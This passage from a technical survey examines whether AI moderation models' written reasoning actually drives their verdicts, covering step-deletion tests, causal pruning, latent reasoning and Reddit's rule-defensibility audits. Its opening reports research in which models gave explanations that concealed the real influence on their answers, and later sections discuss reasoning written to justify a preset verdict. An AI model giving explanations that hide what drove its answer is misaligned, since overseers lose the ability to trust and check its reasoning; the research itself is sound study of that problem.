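In one experiment, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) changed the prompt by reordering the options in the example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote explanations that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. The experiment showed that the traces omitted an influence on the answer, but it didn't test whether the steps in the traces also influenced the answer.

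In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them, reworded them or replaced them with filler text, and recorded how often the answer changed. This varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes many other ways in which researchers have since deleted, shuffled and edited traces. It also mentions a method by Tutek and colleagues (2025) that changes the model instead of the trace, using *unlearning* to remove the information in a step from the model's weights. This method probably suits general knowledge better than moderation, because the information in A3 comes from the post, not the weights.

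### Sufficiency, necessity and both together

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the idea of dependence more precise with definitions from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Let *S* be a trace and *y* the right verdict. Let *S′* be the same trace with one step changed, and write $A_S$ and $A_{S'}$ for the verdicts that follow from each. The probabilities of sufficiency (PS), of necessity (PN) and of both (PNS) are then

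$$\text{PS} = P(A_S = y \mid A_{S'} \neq y)$$

$$\text{PN} = P(A_{S'} \neq y \mid A_S = y)$$

$$\text{PNS} = P(A_S = y \text{ and } A_{S'} \neq y)$$

Sufficiency is the probability that adding a step would correct a verdict that is wrong without it. Necessity is the probability that changing a step would make a verdict wrong when it is right with that step. Yu, Wang and colleagues apply sufficiency to whole traces, comparing each with an empty or incorrect trace, and necessity to single steps. Using the same *S′* throughout makes the three quantities easier to compare.

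Suppose a developer takes trace A and cuts the words "so the verdict is 'keep'" from A4, because those words alone would settle the verdict. The rest of A4, "The rule allows quotation for that purpose", is the exception step. The trace also contains a decorative step, "The post mentions a bus." With both steps in place, the model gives "keep" a probability of 0.92. Removing only the exception step lowers this to 0.31, and removing only the decorative step lowers it to 0.90.

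These figures give a range for PNS rather than an exact value, because PNS concerns what the same run would have done with and without the step. Out of 100 runs, 92 would end in "keep" with the exception step and 31 without it, so at least 61 must change from "keep" to "remove" when the step is deleted. The number could be higher if a few runs change in the opposite direction, but it can't exceed 69, because only 69 runs end in "remove" without the step. PNS therefore lies between 0.61 and 0.69.

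To get a single value, Yu, Wang and colleagues can assume *monotonicity*, which means that making a step incorrect never turns a wrong verdict into a right one. No runs then change in the opposite direction, and PNS is the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\text{PNS} = P(y \mid do(S)) - P(y \mid do(S'))$$

The notation *do(S)* means that the experimenter sets the trace to *S* instead of waiting for the model to write it.

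| | Exception step | Decorative step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "keep" without it | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Necessity | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Monotonicity is doubtful in moderation. Rollout 3 correctly identifies the religious insult but omits the exception and ends in the wrong verdict, "remove". If a developer replaces the correct statement about religion with the false B2, the verdict changes to "keep", which is right. The new mistake cancels the old one, which can easily happen when there are only two verdicts.

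### Pruning a trace step by step

Yu, Wang and colleagues use these definitions to shorten traces. Their algorithm needs the right answer to each question but no step labels:

1. Check that the original trace leads to the right answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Take the first step and have a model write an alternative to it.
3. Have the model continue from the alternative *k* times, without repeating the meaning of the original step or of the steps after it.
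4. Have a validation model *V* score each of the *k* new traces.
5. Subtract the average score from 1 to estimate the step's PNS.
6. Keep the step if the estimate is above a threshold α and drop it otherwise, then go on to the next step.

The estimate in the fifth item is

$$\text{PNS}(s_t) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(\bar{S}^{(i)})$$

where $\bar{S}^{(i)}$ is the *i*-th new trace. Subtracting from 1 is correct if the original trace always leads to the right answer, and in that case the method doesn't need monotonicity. But the algorithm checks the original trace only once. Trace A leads to "keep" 92% of the time, so it would usually pass, and the estimates would then be 0.69 for the exception step and 0.10 for the decorative one. Both are 0.08 higher than the values in the table, which could matter for a step near the threshold.

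The procedure also departs from the definition of necessity in how it replaces steps. The definition requires an incorrect replacement, but the prompts only instruct the model to continue the solution or write a step with a different meaning. The replacement may be a good alternative, so the test partly measures whether the model can find another route to the answer. The validation model evaluates whether the new trace is coherent and logical, as well as whether the answer is right. If it rates a replacement lower for being badly argued, the original step looks more necessary.

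The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct when it simply continues from the earlier steps. AIME is a mathematics competition, and CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Test set | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| AIME | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7% | 23.3% |
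| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7% | 74.5% |

The shorter traces show that many steps in grade-school mathematics could be removed. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the method uses the correct answers while pruning. The average PNS of the remaining steps also rose, which is expected when an algorithm removes the steps with the lowest PNS.

A fairer test is whether pruned traces help models that don't have the answers. Yu, Wang and colleagues used such traces as examples in the prompts of four models. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 4.8 and 7.2 percentage points for two Qwen models and hardly changed for the other two, while the reasoning became 25% to 75% shorter. But limiting each step to five words worked almost as well for the smaller Qwen model. It reached 77.4% accuracy with about 17 words per answer, compared with 77.6% and 99 words for the causal method.

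They also fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces. On CommonsenseQA, these models scored 47.2%, 47.2% and 72.9%, compared with 43.2%, 40.8% and 66.4% when trained on the unpruned versions of the same traces. The higher scores support pruning, but people had checked every pruned trace by hand for necessity, sufficiency and quality, and those checks may explain part of the improvement.

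CommonsenseQA was the only test set outside mathematics. Its questions have one correct option, need only a few steps of reasoning, and don't involve applying a policy or exceptions. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the method would work on a moderation trace.

### When the model repairs the trace

The result of an intervention depends heavily on what the model is allowed to do afterwards. Suppose the developer removes the exception step from trace A and tries three ways of getting a verdict. When the model continues the trace freely, it ends in "keep" about 88% of the time, in line with the earlier example, where seven out of eight rollouts did so after A3.

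| After removing the exception step | Probability of "keep" | Drop from 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives its verdict at once | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| The model continues freely | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| The model continues but may not restate the exception | 0.45 | 0.47 |

If the model continues freely, it usually restores the missing step from the exception in the policy. The drop of 0.04 shows that the model can recover from losing the step, but it also makes the exception look almost as irrelevant as the bus, even though the model restored it because it mattered. Yu, Wang and colleagues instead forbid the model to restate the exception, which measures whether the step is replaceable. The model sometimes produces another argument, for example that someone who condemns an insult isn't insulting anyone. Asking for the verdict at once is the better way to test whether it relied on the text in front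 of the model.

Asking for the verdict right away works less well for an earlier step. If the developer deletes A3 but keeps the exception step, "The rule allows quotation for that purpose" still implies that the author condemned the insult, so the verdict may barely change. Letting the model rewrite everything after A2 doesn't solve the problem, because the model can find the condemnation in the post and restore A3.

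Replacing the step with a contrary claim is a sharper test. The developer could change A3 to "The author agrees with the insult" and let the model continue. If the model relies on its steps, it should conclude that the exception doesn't apply and end in "remove". The model behind trace C will still output "keep". A careful model that corrects the error by writing "In fact, the author condemns it" will also output "keep", so the developer has to read the continuation to see whether the model corrected the claim or ignored it.

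### Information gain as a step score

An alternative is to score a step by how much information it adds about the verdict. For a step $s_t$ and the right verdict *y*, the *information gain* in bits is

$$\text{IG}(s_t) = \log_2 P(y \mid s_{\le t}) - \log_2 P(y \mid s_{<t})$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the text before the step and $s_{\le t}$ includes it. If the exception step raises the probability of "keep" from 0.31 to 0.92, it gains 1.57 bits. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.92, as the decorative step does, gains 0.03 bits.

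This is the change in rollout value on a logarithmic scale, so it also rewards the false step B2, which gains 0.58 bits, and penalises the true step A1, which loses 0.42 bits. The logarithm gives a lot of credit for small increases in the probability of an unlikely verdict. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 gains 1 bit, as much as an increase from 0.45 to 0.90.

A developer without verdict labels could measure how much each step reduces the entropy of the verdict. The exception step lowers this entropy from 0.89 to 0.40 bits. But like other entropy measures, this score does not depend on whether the verdict is right.

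Zhong and colleagues' step reward in *P2S* is related, but it masks the whole trace so far instead of one step, so a useless step can get credit for the steps before it. Yu, Wang and colleagues use their interventions to select training examples and do not turn the scores into a reward for reinforcement learning. Neither study tested its method on content moderation.

### Two sufficient reasons

Necessity gives misleading results when a verdict has more than one good reason. Suppose the platform adds a rule against threats, and a user writes in his own voice that people of a certain religion are vermin and that he will beat up the next one he meets. The model's trace includes the claims that the post insults people for their religion and that it threatens violence. The probability of "remove" might change as follows.

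| Steps in the trace | Probability of "remove" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 |
| The threat only | 0.97 |
| The insult only | 0.96 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Deleting the insult step lowers the probability of the verdict "remove" by 0.01, and deleting the threat step lowers it by 0.02, so neither looks necessary. Deleting both lowers it by 0.88. The verdict is *overdetermined*, meaning that either reason would have been enough alone. A sufficiency test detects this by adding one step to a trace that has neither. Adding the insult step raises the probability of "remove" from 0.10 to 0.96.

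A pruning algorithm could do harm here. If it tests each step with the other still in the trace, both the insult step and the threat step get low scores, and it removes both. If it deletes the insult step before testing the threat step, the threat step becomes necessary and stays. An explanation based on the pruned trace would then mention only the threat, and the user might reasonably conclude that he could repost the insult.

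The developer can avoid this by removing steps in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. A trace with ten steps has 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups in total. As a compromise, removing all the steps that cite a rule at once would require fewer tests.

### False steps and strange edits

Trace B has the opposite problem, because its verdict depends on a false step. In the earlier example, four of the eight rollouts from B1 ended in "keep", which gives B2 a PNS estimate of 0.5 if the model may continue freely. Seven of the eight rollouts from A3 ended in "keep", which gives A4 an estimate of 0.125. With a threshold of 0.3, an algorithm would keep the false step B2 and prune A4, which applies the exception soundly.

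A causal check shows the developer how much damage the error in B2 could do, though it can't identify B2 as false. A false step that determines the verdict will cause mistakes on other posts, whereas a false remark about the bus would be a minor flaw. A team with limited time could run the causal check first and have people examine only the high-scoring steps, but it should treat overdetermined verdicts separately.

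The result also depends on whether the edit is natural. Suppose the developer replaces A3 with random words and the probability of "keep" falls to 0.60. The verdict may depend on A3, or the random words themselves may have disrupted the model's output. The developer can check by replacing the decorative step with the same words. If the probability falls just as far, the drop is weak evidence that the verdict depends on A3. Welch and colleagues used a similar control when they masked randomly chosen tokens as well as mentions of the answer.

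Yu, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by having a model write the replacements so that they read like ordinary reasoning, but they still list the quality of these replacements among the main difficulties. Their definitions also assume *exogeneity*, meaning that each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps. Under this assumption, a step has the same effect whether an experimenter inserts it or the model writes it. This is more plausible for a small change of wording than for a sentence the model would almost never write.

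### Making the verdict depend on the reasoning

A developer can also design the system so that the verdict must depend on the written reasoning. One model call reads the post and writes down findings. A second call receives the findings and the policy, but not the post, and gives the verdict. If the developer deletes A3 from the findings, the second call can't restore it by rereading the post, so the test shows much more clearly whether the verdict depends on A3.

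In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought built systems that split a task across several model calls. For example, one system identifies the placebo used in a clinical trial by first finding the most relevant section of the paper and then answering from that section. If the answer is wrong, a developer can see whether the system chose the wrong section or drew the wrong answer from the right one. The developer then refines the step that failed, for instance by splitting it further, and tries again.

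This process raised accuracy on the placebo task from 25% with a simpler system to 65%. Accuracy also rose from 53% to 70% on a task about whether trial participants adhered to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers on language processing. The developers had the correct answers while refining each system, but they measured these gains on separate test sets. The results show that people can use the intermediate outputs to find and fix errors, but the results don't measure how strongly each answer depended on each step.

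The design guarantees that the findings are the second call's only source of information about the post, but the findings may be false. If the first call writes B2, the second will output "keep" for the wrong reason. The first call might also choose a verdict and then write findings to fit it, so the post-hoc rationale would just move to the first call. A short list of findings may also fail to convey sarcasm or the tone of an image.

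### When the verdict comes first

Some models give a verdict before they reason. Because a language model writes from left to right, the reasoning can't have influenced that verdict. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation model for text and images that is designed to make the later reasoning useful. In its slow mode, the model writes "safe" or "unsafe", checks the content against each rule, and then gives a final answer that can differ from the first.

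The researchers warn that fine-tuning can make the first verdict "sticky", so that the reasoning merely justifies it. Their training data may have contributed to this, because they required the first verdict, the reasoning and the evidence in each example to agree. The model therefore probably saw few examples in which the reasoning overturned the first verdict.

They address the problem during reinforcement learning, using a method related to GRPO. The reward depends only on the final answer, with a weight of 0.8 on the correct safe or unsafe verdict and 0.2 on naming the right rule. The update skips the first token, which holds the opening verdict. Suppose a rollout for the bus post opens with "unsafe", finds the exception and ends with "safe". It gets the full reward, so an ordinary update would make all its text more likely, including the wrong opening verdict. Skipping the first token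 means that training reinforces only the reasoning and the final answer.

The mask stops the reward from directly reinforcing the opening verdict, but the verdict stays in the model's context and can still influence its reasoning. Bai and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 examples with changing rules. In half of the examples, a rule change reversed the usual verdict. Accuracy was 70.9% after fine-tuning and 74.2% after reinforcement learning in slow mode. The comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because the reinforcement learning also added a new reward and concentrated on difficult examples.

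After reinforcement learning, the fast mode, which skips the reasoning, scored 72.0% on the same test. The reasoning therefore corrected somewhat more verdicts than it made wrong. A direct test would force the model to open with the opposite verdict and measure how often the final answer matches it. If the bus post ends in "safe" after a forced "safe" and in "unsafe" after a forced "unsafe", the rule checks in between have little effect on the final answer.

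*SingGuard* also has a hybrid mode, which stops after the opening verdict if the model is confident enough. This mode took an average of 0.67 seconds per example, compared with 7.28 seconds in slow mode. If full reasoning took the usual 7.28 seconds, at most about 9% of examples went on to it. For the rest, the model wrote no reasoning to check, and a confident mistake would become the final verdict.

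### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally, and write out only the answer. Developers can't read these states as sentences, but they can alter them. Li, Bai and colleagues studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI, each with six hidden steps. They set one step to zero, let the model continue, and counted how often the answer changed. This *flip rate* needs no labels because it compares the new answer with the model's original one.

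On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more when they lost a single step. On CommonsenseQA, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. Steps in the middle often mattered more than those at either end, and stronger models changed their answers less. In another test, the researchers stopped the hidden reasoning early and asked for the answer. The first few steps were enough for most of the CommonsenseQA questions that a model could solve, while later steps often helped on GSM8K. The study didn't test moderation, but if moderation is more like CommonsenseQA in this respect, many verdicts may depend only weakly on any single hidden step.

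Setting a state to zero is a severe edit. Such a state may never have occurred in training, so a changed answer could reflect general disruption, as it could when random words replace A3. A low flip rate is also ambiguous, because another state may carry the same information.

The researchers also examined yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied from run to run. The probabilities that the models gave to each answer favoured one side early on, but a readout of the hidden states showed considerable support for both answers until the last step. A developer who looked only at the probabilities might conclude that the model had settled its verdict and that the later steps had no effect on it, even though the hidden states still partly supported the other verdict.

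*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) applies hidden reasoning to moderation. Its model uses four hidden steps to analyse the user's intent and six to compare the content with the policy, then writes a verdict and the number of any rule that the content breaks. It took about 0.75 seconds per example, compared with 8.4 seconds for a similar-sized model that writes out its reasoning. On a benchmark of custom policies, accuracy was 72.2% with the ten hidden steps and 68.1% for a version without any. The hidden steps as a group therefore seem to improve the verdicts, but this comparison doesn't show what any one step contributes.

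During training, the model also had to reconstruct short written summaries of the intent and the relevant rules using its hidden states. The developers discard the reconstruction components after training. A team could keep them and generate a summary for each verdict, but it would need to test whether the summary matched what the hidden states did.

Li, Zhao and Xiao also describe an intervention that works whether or not a model shows its reasoning. They took content that broke a rule, then deleted that rule from the policy and kept the others, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B gave that verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. A model that calls most content safe would also do well on this test, so a developer should compare these verdicts with the model's verdicts under the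 full policy. For the bus post, the equivalent test would delete the exception for quotation. If the model still outputs "keep", something other than the exception led to that verdict.

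## Checking whether the written rules support the reasoning

A user appealing a removal needs to know whether a rule in the policy supports the model's verdict. Deleting the rule shows only whether the verdict changes without it.

A verdict is *derivable* if it follows from the written rules and the facts of the case alone. Some platforms also accept premises from precedents (earlier decisions on similar posts). A verdict can be derivable even if its trace is not a valid derivation. For example, if the trace for the bus post reaches "keep" on the grounds that only nine people have read it, the trace is invalid, but "keep" is still derivable through the exception for quotation.

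### When the rules permit both verdicts

Let *C* be the content, *R* the rules and *P* the precedents. The derivable verdicts form a set:

$$V(C,R,P) = \{\,y : \text{a valid derivation leads from } C, R, P \text{ to } y\,\}$$

For the original bus post, the set contains only "keep". If the post ended "Nobody should have to hear that on a bus," the rule would not settle whether the author was condemning the insult or only the place. The set would then contain both verdicts, making correctness *set-valued*.

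A test set normally records one label per post, so when the rules permit either verdict, it counts one of them as an error. Suppose a community's rules clearly forbid 100 of 1,000 posts, clearly allow 800 and permit either verdict on the other 100. The moderators remove those last 100 posts and a model keeps them. The model's recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.67, although the rules support every verdict it gave.

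O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, call this the Agreement Trap. They don't consider vague rules a defect, because such rules let moderators handle situations nobody foresaw. In April 2026 they proposed a way to measure how far the rules support a verdict and how often the rules also allow the opposite one.

### Reddit's defensibility framework

The framework uses two models. A moderating model proposes to approve or remove a post. An auditing model then receives the post, Reddit's platform-wide rules, the community's own rules, any precedents and the proposed verdict. It rates the verdict at one of three levels:

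- **Level 1, robustly defensible:** an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the verdict.
- **Level 2, plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the verdict.
- **Level 3, indefensible:** no explicit rule authorises the verdict, the post complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning uses concepts that the rules don't contain.

The auditor fills in a form with five fields, always in the same order:

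1. its chain of reasoning;
2. the rule it cites;
3. the weight of precedent (high, medium or low);
4. an "inverse check", which records whether the rules could also support the opposite verdict;
5. the level.

This order makes the auditor name a rule before it rates the verdict. However, the proposed verdict is in its prompt from the start, so the auditor may still search for a rule that fits it.

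Two indices summarise a set of *N* audits:

$$\text{Defensibility Index} = \frac{\text{verdicts at level 1 or 2}}{N}, \qquad \text{Ambiguity Index} = \frac{\text{inverse checks answered "yes"}}{N}$$

O'Herlihy and Català set targets of at least 0.90 for the Defensibility Index and at most 0.15 for the Ambiguity Index.

The Ambiguity Index probably overstates ambiguity. In audits of a random sample, the inverse check came out "yes" for 2% to 3% of level 1 verdicts, about 60% of level 2 verdicts and 86% to 91% of level 3 verdicts. The researchers interpret the level 3 cases as ones where strong rules support both actions. A simpler explanation is that the opposite of an indefensible verdict is often correct. About 8% of the verdicts were indefensible. These cases contribute about 7 percentage points to an index of 22%, so nearly a third of the measured ambiguity could be ordinary error.

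### A signal from the auditor's token probabilities

The auditor's confidence in its final output was of little use, since it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the classification changed completely. The researchers therefore developed the *Probabilistic Defensibility Signal*, which combines the auditor's probabilities at three points in the form:

$$S = \exp\bigl[\alpha\,\lambda - \beta\,H - \gamma\,\sigma\bigr], \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

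Here λ is the log probability of the most likely level, *H* is the entropy of the auditor's choice among high, medium and low precedent weight, and σ is the probability of "yes" in the inverse check divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The signal needs no extra model calls because the auditor already computes these probabilities.

The researchers fitted the weights on 19,899 audits so that *S* would predict whether the auditor rated a verdict defensible, which gave α = 0.629, β = 0.011 and γ = 0.360. The entropy weight, β, is almost zero because entropy mainly distinguishes level 1 from level 2, and the fitting treated both as defensible.

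The table applies the formula to three invented audits.

| Audited verdict | Most likely level | *H* (bits) | σ | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep" for the original bus post | Level 1, probability 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "Keep" for the post ending "on a bus" | Level 2, probability 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| "Remove" for the original bus post | Level 3, probability 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

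*S* is supposed to estimate the probability that a verdict is not indefensible. In the last row, the auditor is 97% sure that the verdict is indefensible, yet *S* is 0.70, higher than for the plausibly defensible verdict above it. This happens because λ depends on the probability of the most probable level, but not on which level that is. Even if the auditor is certain of level 3 and certain that the rules support the opposite verdict, *S* is still about 0.70.

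The reported averages fit this explanation. On the random sample, *S* averaged about 0.90 for defensible verdicts and 0.71 for indefensible ones. Its average calibration error was only 4 to 6 percentage points, but more than nine in ten verdicts in that sample were defensible, so a score near 0.9 was usually about right. A team looking for indefensible verdicts would do better to read the level the auditor chose and use the probabilities to check how much probability the auditor gave it.

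### Agreement with moderators and support from the rules

O'Herlihy and Català used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to audit more than 193,000 past decisions. Their random sample represents normal traffic in 398 communities, while their balanced sample contains more contested cases.

| Measure | Random sample (26,902) | Balanced sample (19,899) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators' labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
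| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives rated defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Agrees with the moderator but rated indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

A false negative is a post that a moderator removed and the model approved. The auditor found support in the rules for about 80% of these approvals.

The 46.6-point gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index on the random sample overstates the difference between agreement and defensibility. F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderator approved, while the Defensibility Index covers every verdict. The balanced sample allows a fairer comparison. The model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of its 19,899 posts, so they agreed on 66%. That is 21 points below the Defensibility Index of 87.3%, compared with a gap of 33 points when agreement is measured by F1.

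The auditor rated 80.6% of the verdicts that differed from the moderators' in the balanced sample as defensible. The other totals imply that it gave the same rating to about 91% of the verdicts that matched. These rates are close, so either Reddit's rules often support more than one verdict or the auditor is lenient.

Auditing the opposite verdict for every post would help decide between these explanations, because a lenient auditor would accept both verdicts on most posts. The researchers ran a smaller test of this kind with 123 deliberately reversed decisions. The signal, combined with a check that the cited rule text existed, flagged 115 of them, which suggests that the auditor doesn't accept every verdict it is given. In the same series of tests, some verdicts that cited a real rule but misapplied it went undetected.

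A verdict that is defensible under the written rules may still be unwelcome, because moderators sometimes enforce their community's unwritten customs. A model that follows only the written rules will approve posts that regular members expect to see removed. The audit can reveal such a custom, but the community has to decide whether to write it down or abandon it.

Reddit's researchers also tested the indices for deciding where to automate moderation. Their rule automates decisions in a community if it has at least 25 audited decisions and meets both targets, and sends other communities' posts to human reviewers. On past data, it would have automated 78.6% of decisions and lowered the share of indefensible verdicts from 5.66% to 2.72%. That is a fall of about half, although the researchers report it as 64.9%.

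The indices can also help identify which remedy a community needs. In 65 of the 270 communities with enough data, the Defensibility Index averaged 92.2% but the Ambiguity Index averaged 23.0%. Clearer rules would probably help these communities more than retraining the model would. In another 40, the Defensibility Index was only 67.7%, which suggests that the verdicts also contain errors.

### The same rules at three levels of detail

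If the Ambiguity Index measures a property of the rules, it should fall when the rules become more precise. O'Herlihy and Català tested this on 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have published three versions of their rules. They changed only the rule text and kept the posts, verdicts and auditor the same.

| Rule text shown to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible verdicts |
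|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Titles with short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

The short descriptions accounted for most of the improvement. Removals changed much more than approvals. The auditor found 32.0% of removals ambiguous with titles alone and 10.2% with either longer version. The share of removals at level 1 rose from 48.5% to 74.6%. An approval needs only the absence of a violation, but a removal needs a rule that forbids the post, so a vague title often leaves the removal at level 2.

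An auditor who sees only the title "No religious insults" could find support for removing the bus post. The full rule makes an exception for quoting an insult to condemn it, so the only verdict that follows from it is "keep". A developer who gives a moderation model only the rule titles therefore leaves it to infer the exceptions.

This is the framework's most convincing experiment, because it changes one thing and measures the effect. It doesn't show whether the longer text made the correct verdict clearer or only made the auditor more confident. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would test this. Few communities have rules as mature as r/AskReddit's, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

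### Stable verdicts with unstable justifications

The researchers also audited 100 contested cases 1,000 times each at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output less random. Half of these cases had changed rating in a preliminary test. Each case kept the same verdict in all 1,000 runs, with 84 cases approved and 16 removed. The ratings were much less stable. In half of the cases, the auditor's most common rating appeared in fewer than 80% of the runs. In 44 cases, the auditor rated the verdict indefensible in 10% to 90% of the runs.

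A measure such as conditional decision entropy would not detect this instability, because it depends only on how settled the verdict is. For the bus post, an auditor might cite the exception in one run and call the same verdict unsupported in the next. A team that audited the post once would see only one of these ratings.

The stability of the verdicts is less informative. In the framework, the auditor receives the proposed verdict as a fixed input and produces only a rating. If the researchers followed this design in the repeated runs, the verdicts could not have changed, so their stability would not show how consistently a moderating model decides.

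O'Herlihy and Català repeated the test at three higher temperatures, for 400,000 runs in total. At every temperature, the signal varied about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much in the cases chosen for instability as in the others. They argue that random sampling would have pushed this ratio towards 1, so the variation must come mostly from ambiguous rules. But the signal could also vary on the same cases at every temperature if the auditor interprets a rule poorly.

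### Does the auditor measure more than its own preferences?

An index calculated from one model's ratings may measure that model's preferences instead of the rules. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge this risk of circularity and offer four replies.

One reply to the concern that the auditor simply favours the moderating model's verdicts is that it rated a large number of disagreements defensible. The researchers argue that such a bias would have made the Defensibility Index low. This seems backwards, since a biased auditor would rate the verdicts too generously and the index would be high, as it was in the experiment. The bias is a real risk because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both moderator and auditor when they calibrated the signal on the balanced sample.

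Another reply is that the ratings in the r/AskReddit experiment responded to the rule text, which a fixed preference for certain verdicts could not explain. However, an auditor can respond to a rule and still misread it.

The paper also reports that the signal varies more in cases the auditor calls ambiguous. Both measurements come from the same auditor, so their agreement shows that the auditor is consistent with itself.

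The remaining reply uses independent human judgments. In a survey, 121 people rated how defensible the verdicts were in 30 cases. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with both the signal and the auditor's levels. This is the best evidence against circularity, but with only 30 cases, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 0.8. A rank correlation also compares only the order of the cases, so people could rank them much as the auditor does and still consider far fewer of the verdicts defensible.

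O'Herlihy and Català have not tested an auditor from another model family, and they caution that raw signals from different auditors aren't comparable without separate calibration. Running a second auditor on the same cases would show how much the indices depend on the choice of auditor. The framework remains a research method, and Reddit has not used its results in enforcement.

### Auditing a verdict and auditing a trace

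Reddit's auditor receives the moderating model's verdict and looks for its own derivation of it, without reading the model's trace. For the bus post, a competent auditor would find the exception for quotation and rate "keep" at level 1, whether the moderating model had written trace A, B or C. The audit therefore shows that good reasons for the verdict exist, but not that the model gave them.

A developer could include the trace in the auditor's input. The auditor could then accept the trace's description of the post and check only whether the rules support the verdict given that description, or check the description as well. The table also includes the trace in which the post stays up because it has nine readers.

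| What the auditor checks | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C | Nine-readers trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Whether the rules lead from the stated facts to the verdict | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The stated facts as well | Passes | Fails at B2 | Passes | Fails |

Trace B passes the middle check because it applies the rule correctly to a mistaken description of the post. Trace C passes every check because it has the same text as trace A.

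### Testing each part of a decision

*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the parts of a moderation decision in advance. It breaks public policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules. A rule can concern the content, the setting where someone sees it, or a purpose that justifies it. The paper also records 92 relations between the rules, such as one rule overriding another or applying only if another does.

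In the bus policy, "the post insults people for their religion" would be a content rule, and "the author quotes the insult to condemn it" would be a justification rule that overrides it. Separating the two kinds of rule helps distinguish mistakes that lead to the same verdict. In the earlier example, rollouts 3 and 4 both end in "remove", but rollout 3 leaves out the justification, while rollout 4 states that the author condemns the insult but doesn't apply the override.

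The benchmark has 2,166 cases that pair an image with text. The evidence is enough for a verdict in 918 of them. The other 1,248 lack information about the audience or the purpose, such as whether someone posted an image of an injury for medical education. More context would settle these cases, because the rule is clear and only a fact is missing. Only a clearer rule or a precedent would settle Reddit's ambiguous cases, because a vague rule can permit two verdicts even when all the facts are known.

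The researchers tested ten models, and two human experts did the same tasks on part of the data. All scores except those in the last row are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules the case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether the evidence is enough | 64.5 | 88.9 |
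| Give a verdict once the missing context arrives | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Get every context for the same case right (accuracy) | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The last two rows show how a model can give reasonable individual verdicts without applying the policy consistently. It might permit an injury photograph for medical education, then make the wrong decision when the same photograph is for a general audience.

Safety training didn't necessarily help with exceptions. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model built for moderation, scored highest on content rules, at 83.7, but scored zero on override relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of similar size, scored 62.4 on content rules and 38.2 on override relations. A model with LLaVAGuard's scores could detect the insult in the bus post and still get the exception's effect wrong.

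Giving models the relevant rule structure did little to help them recognise insufficient evidence. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. Asking models to reason first helped even less, and it lowered one model's score by 4.4 points.

To build the benchmark, two experts divided each policy statement into rules and relations, and a third resolved their disagreements. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 proposed labels for the individual cases. Experts settled every case where the proposed labels differed and checked 300 of the cases where they matched. These labels serve much the same purpose as step labels, but they cover a fixed set of questions rather than the steps a model writes, so a model could answer every question correctly and still give a false reason in its own trace.

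### Scoring each step of medical reasoning

In medicine, evidence from studies and guidelines is the equivalent of a platform's rules. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models that search medical texts before answering exam questions. It judged each step by five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion.

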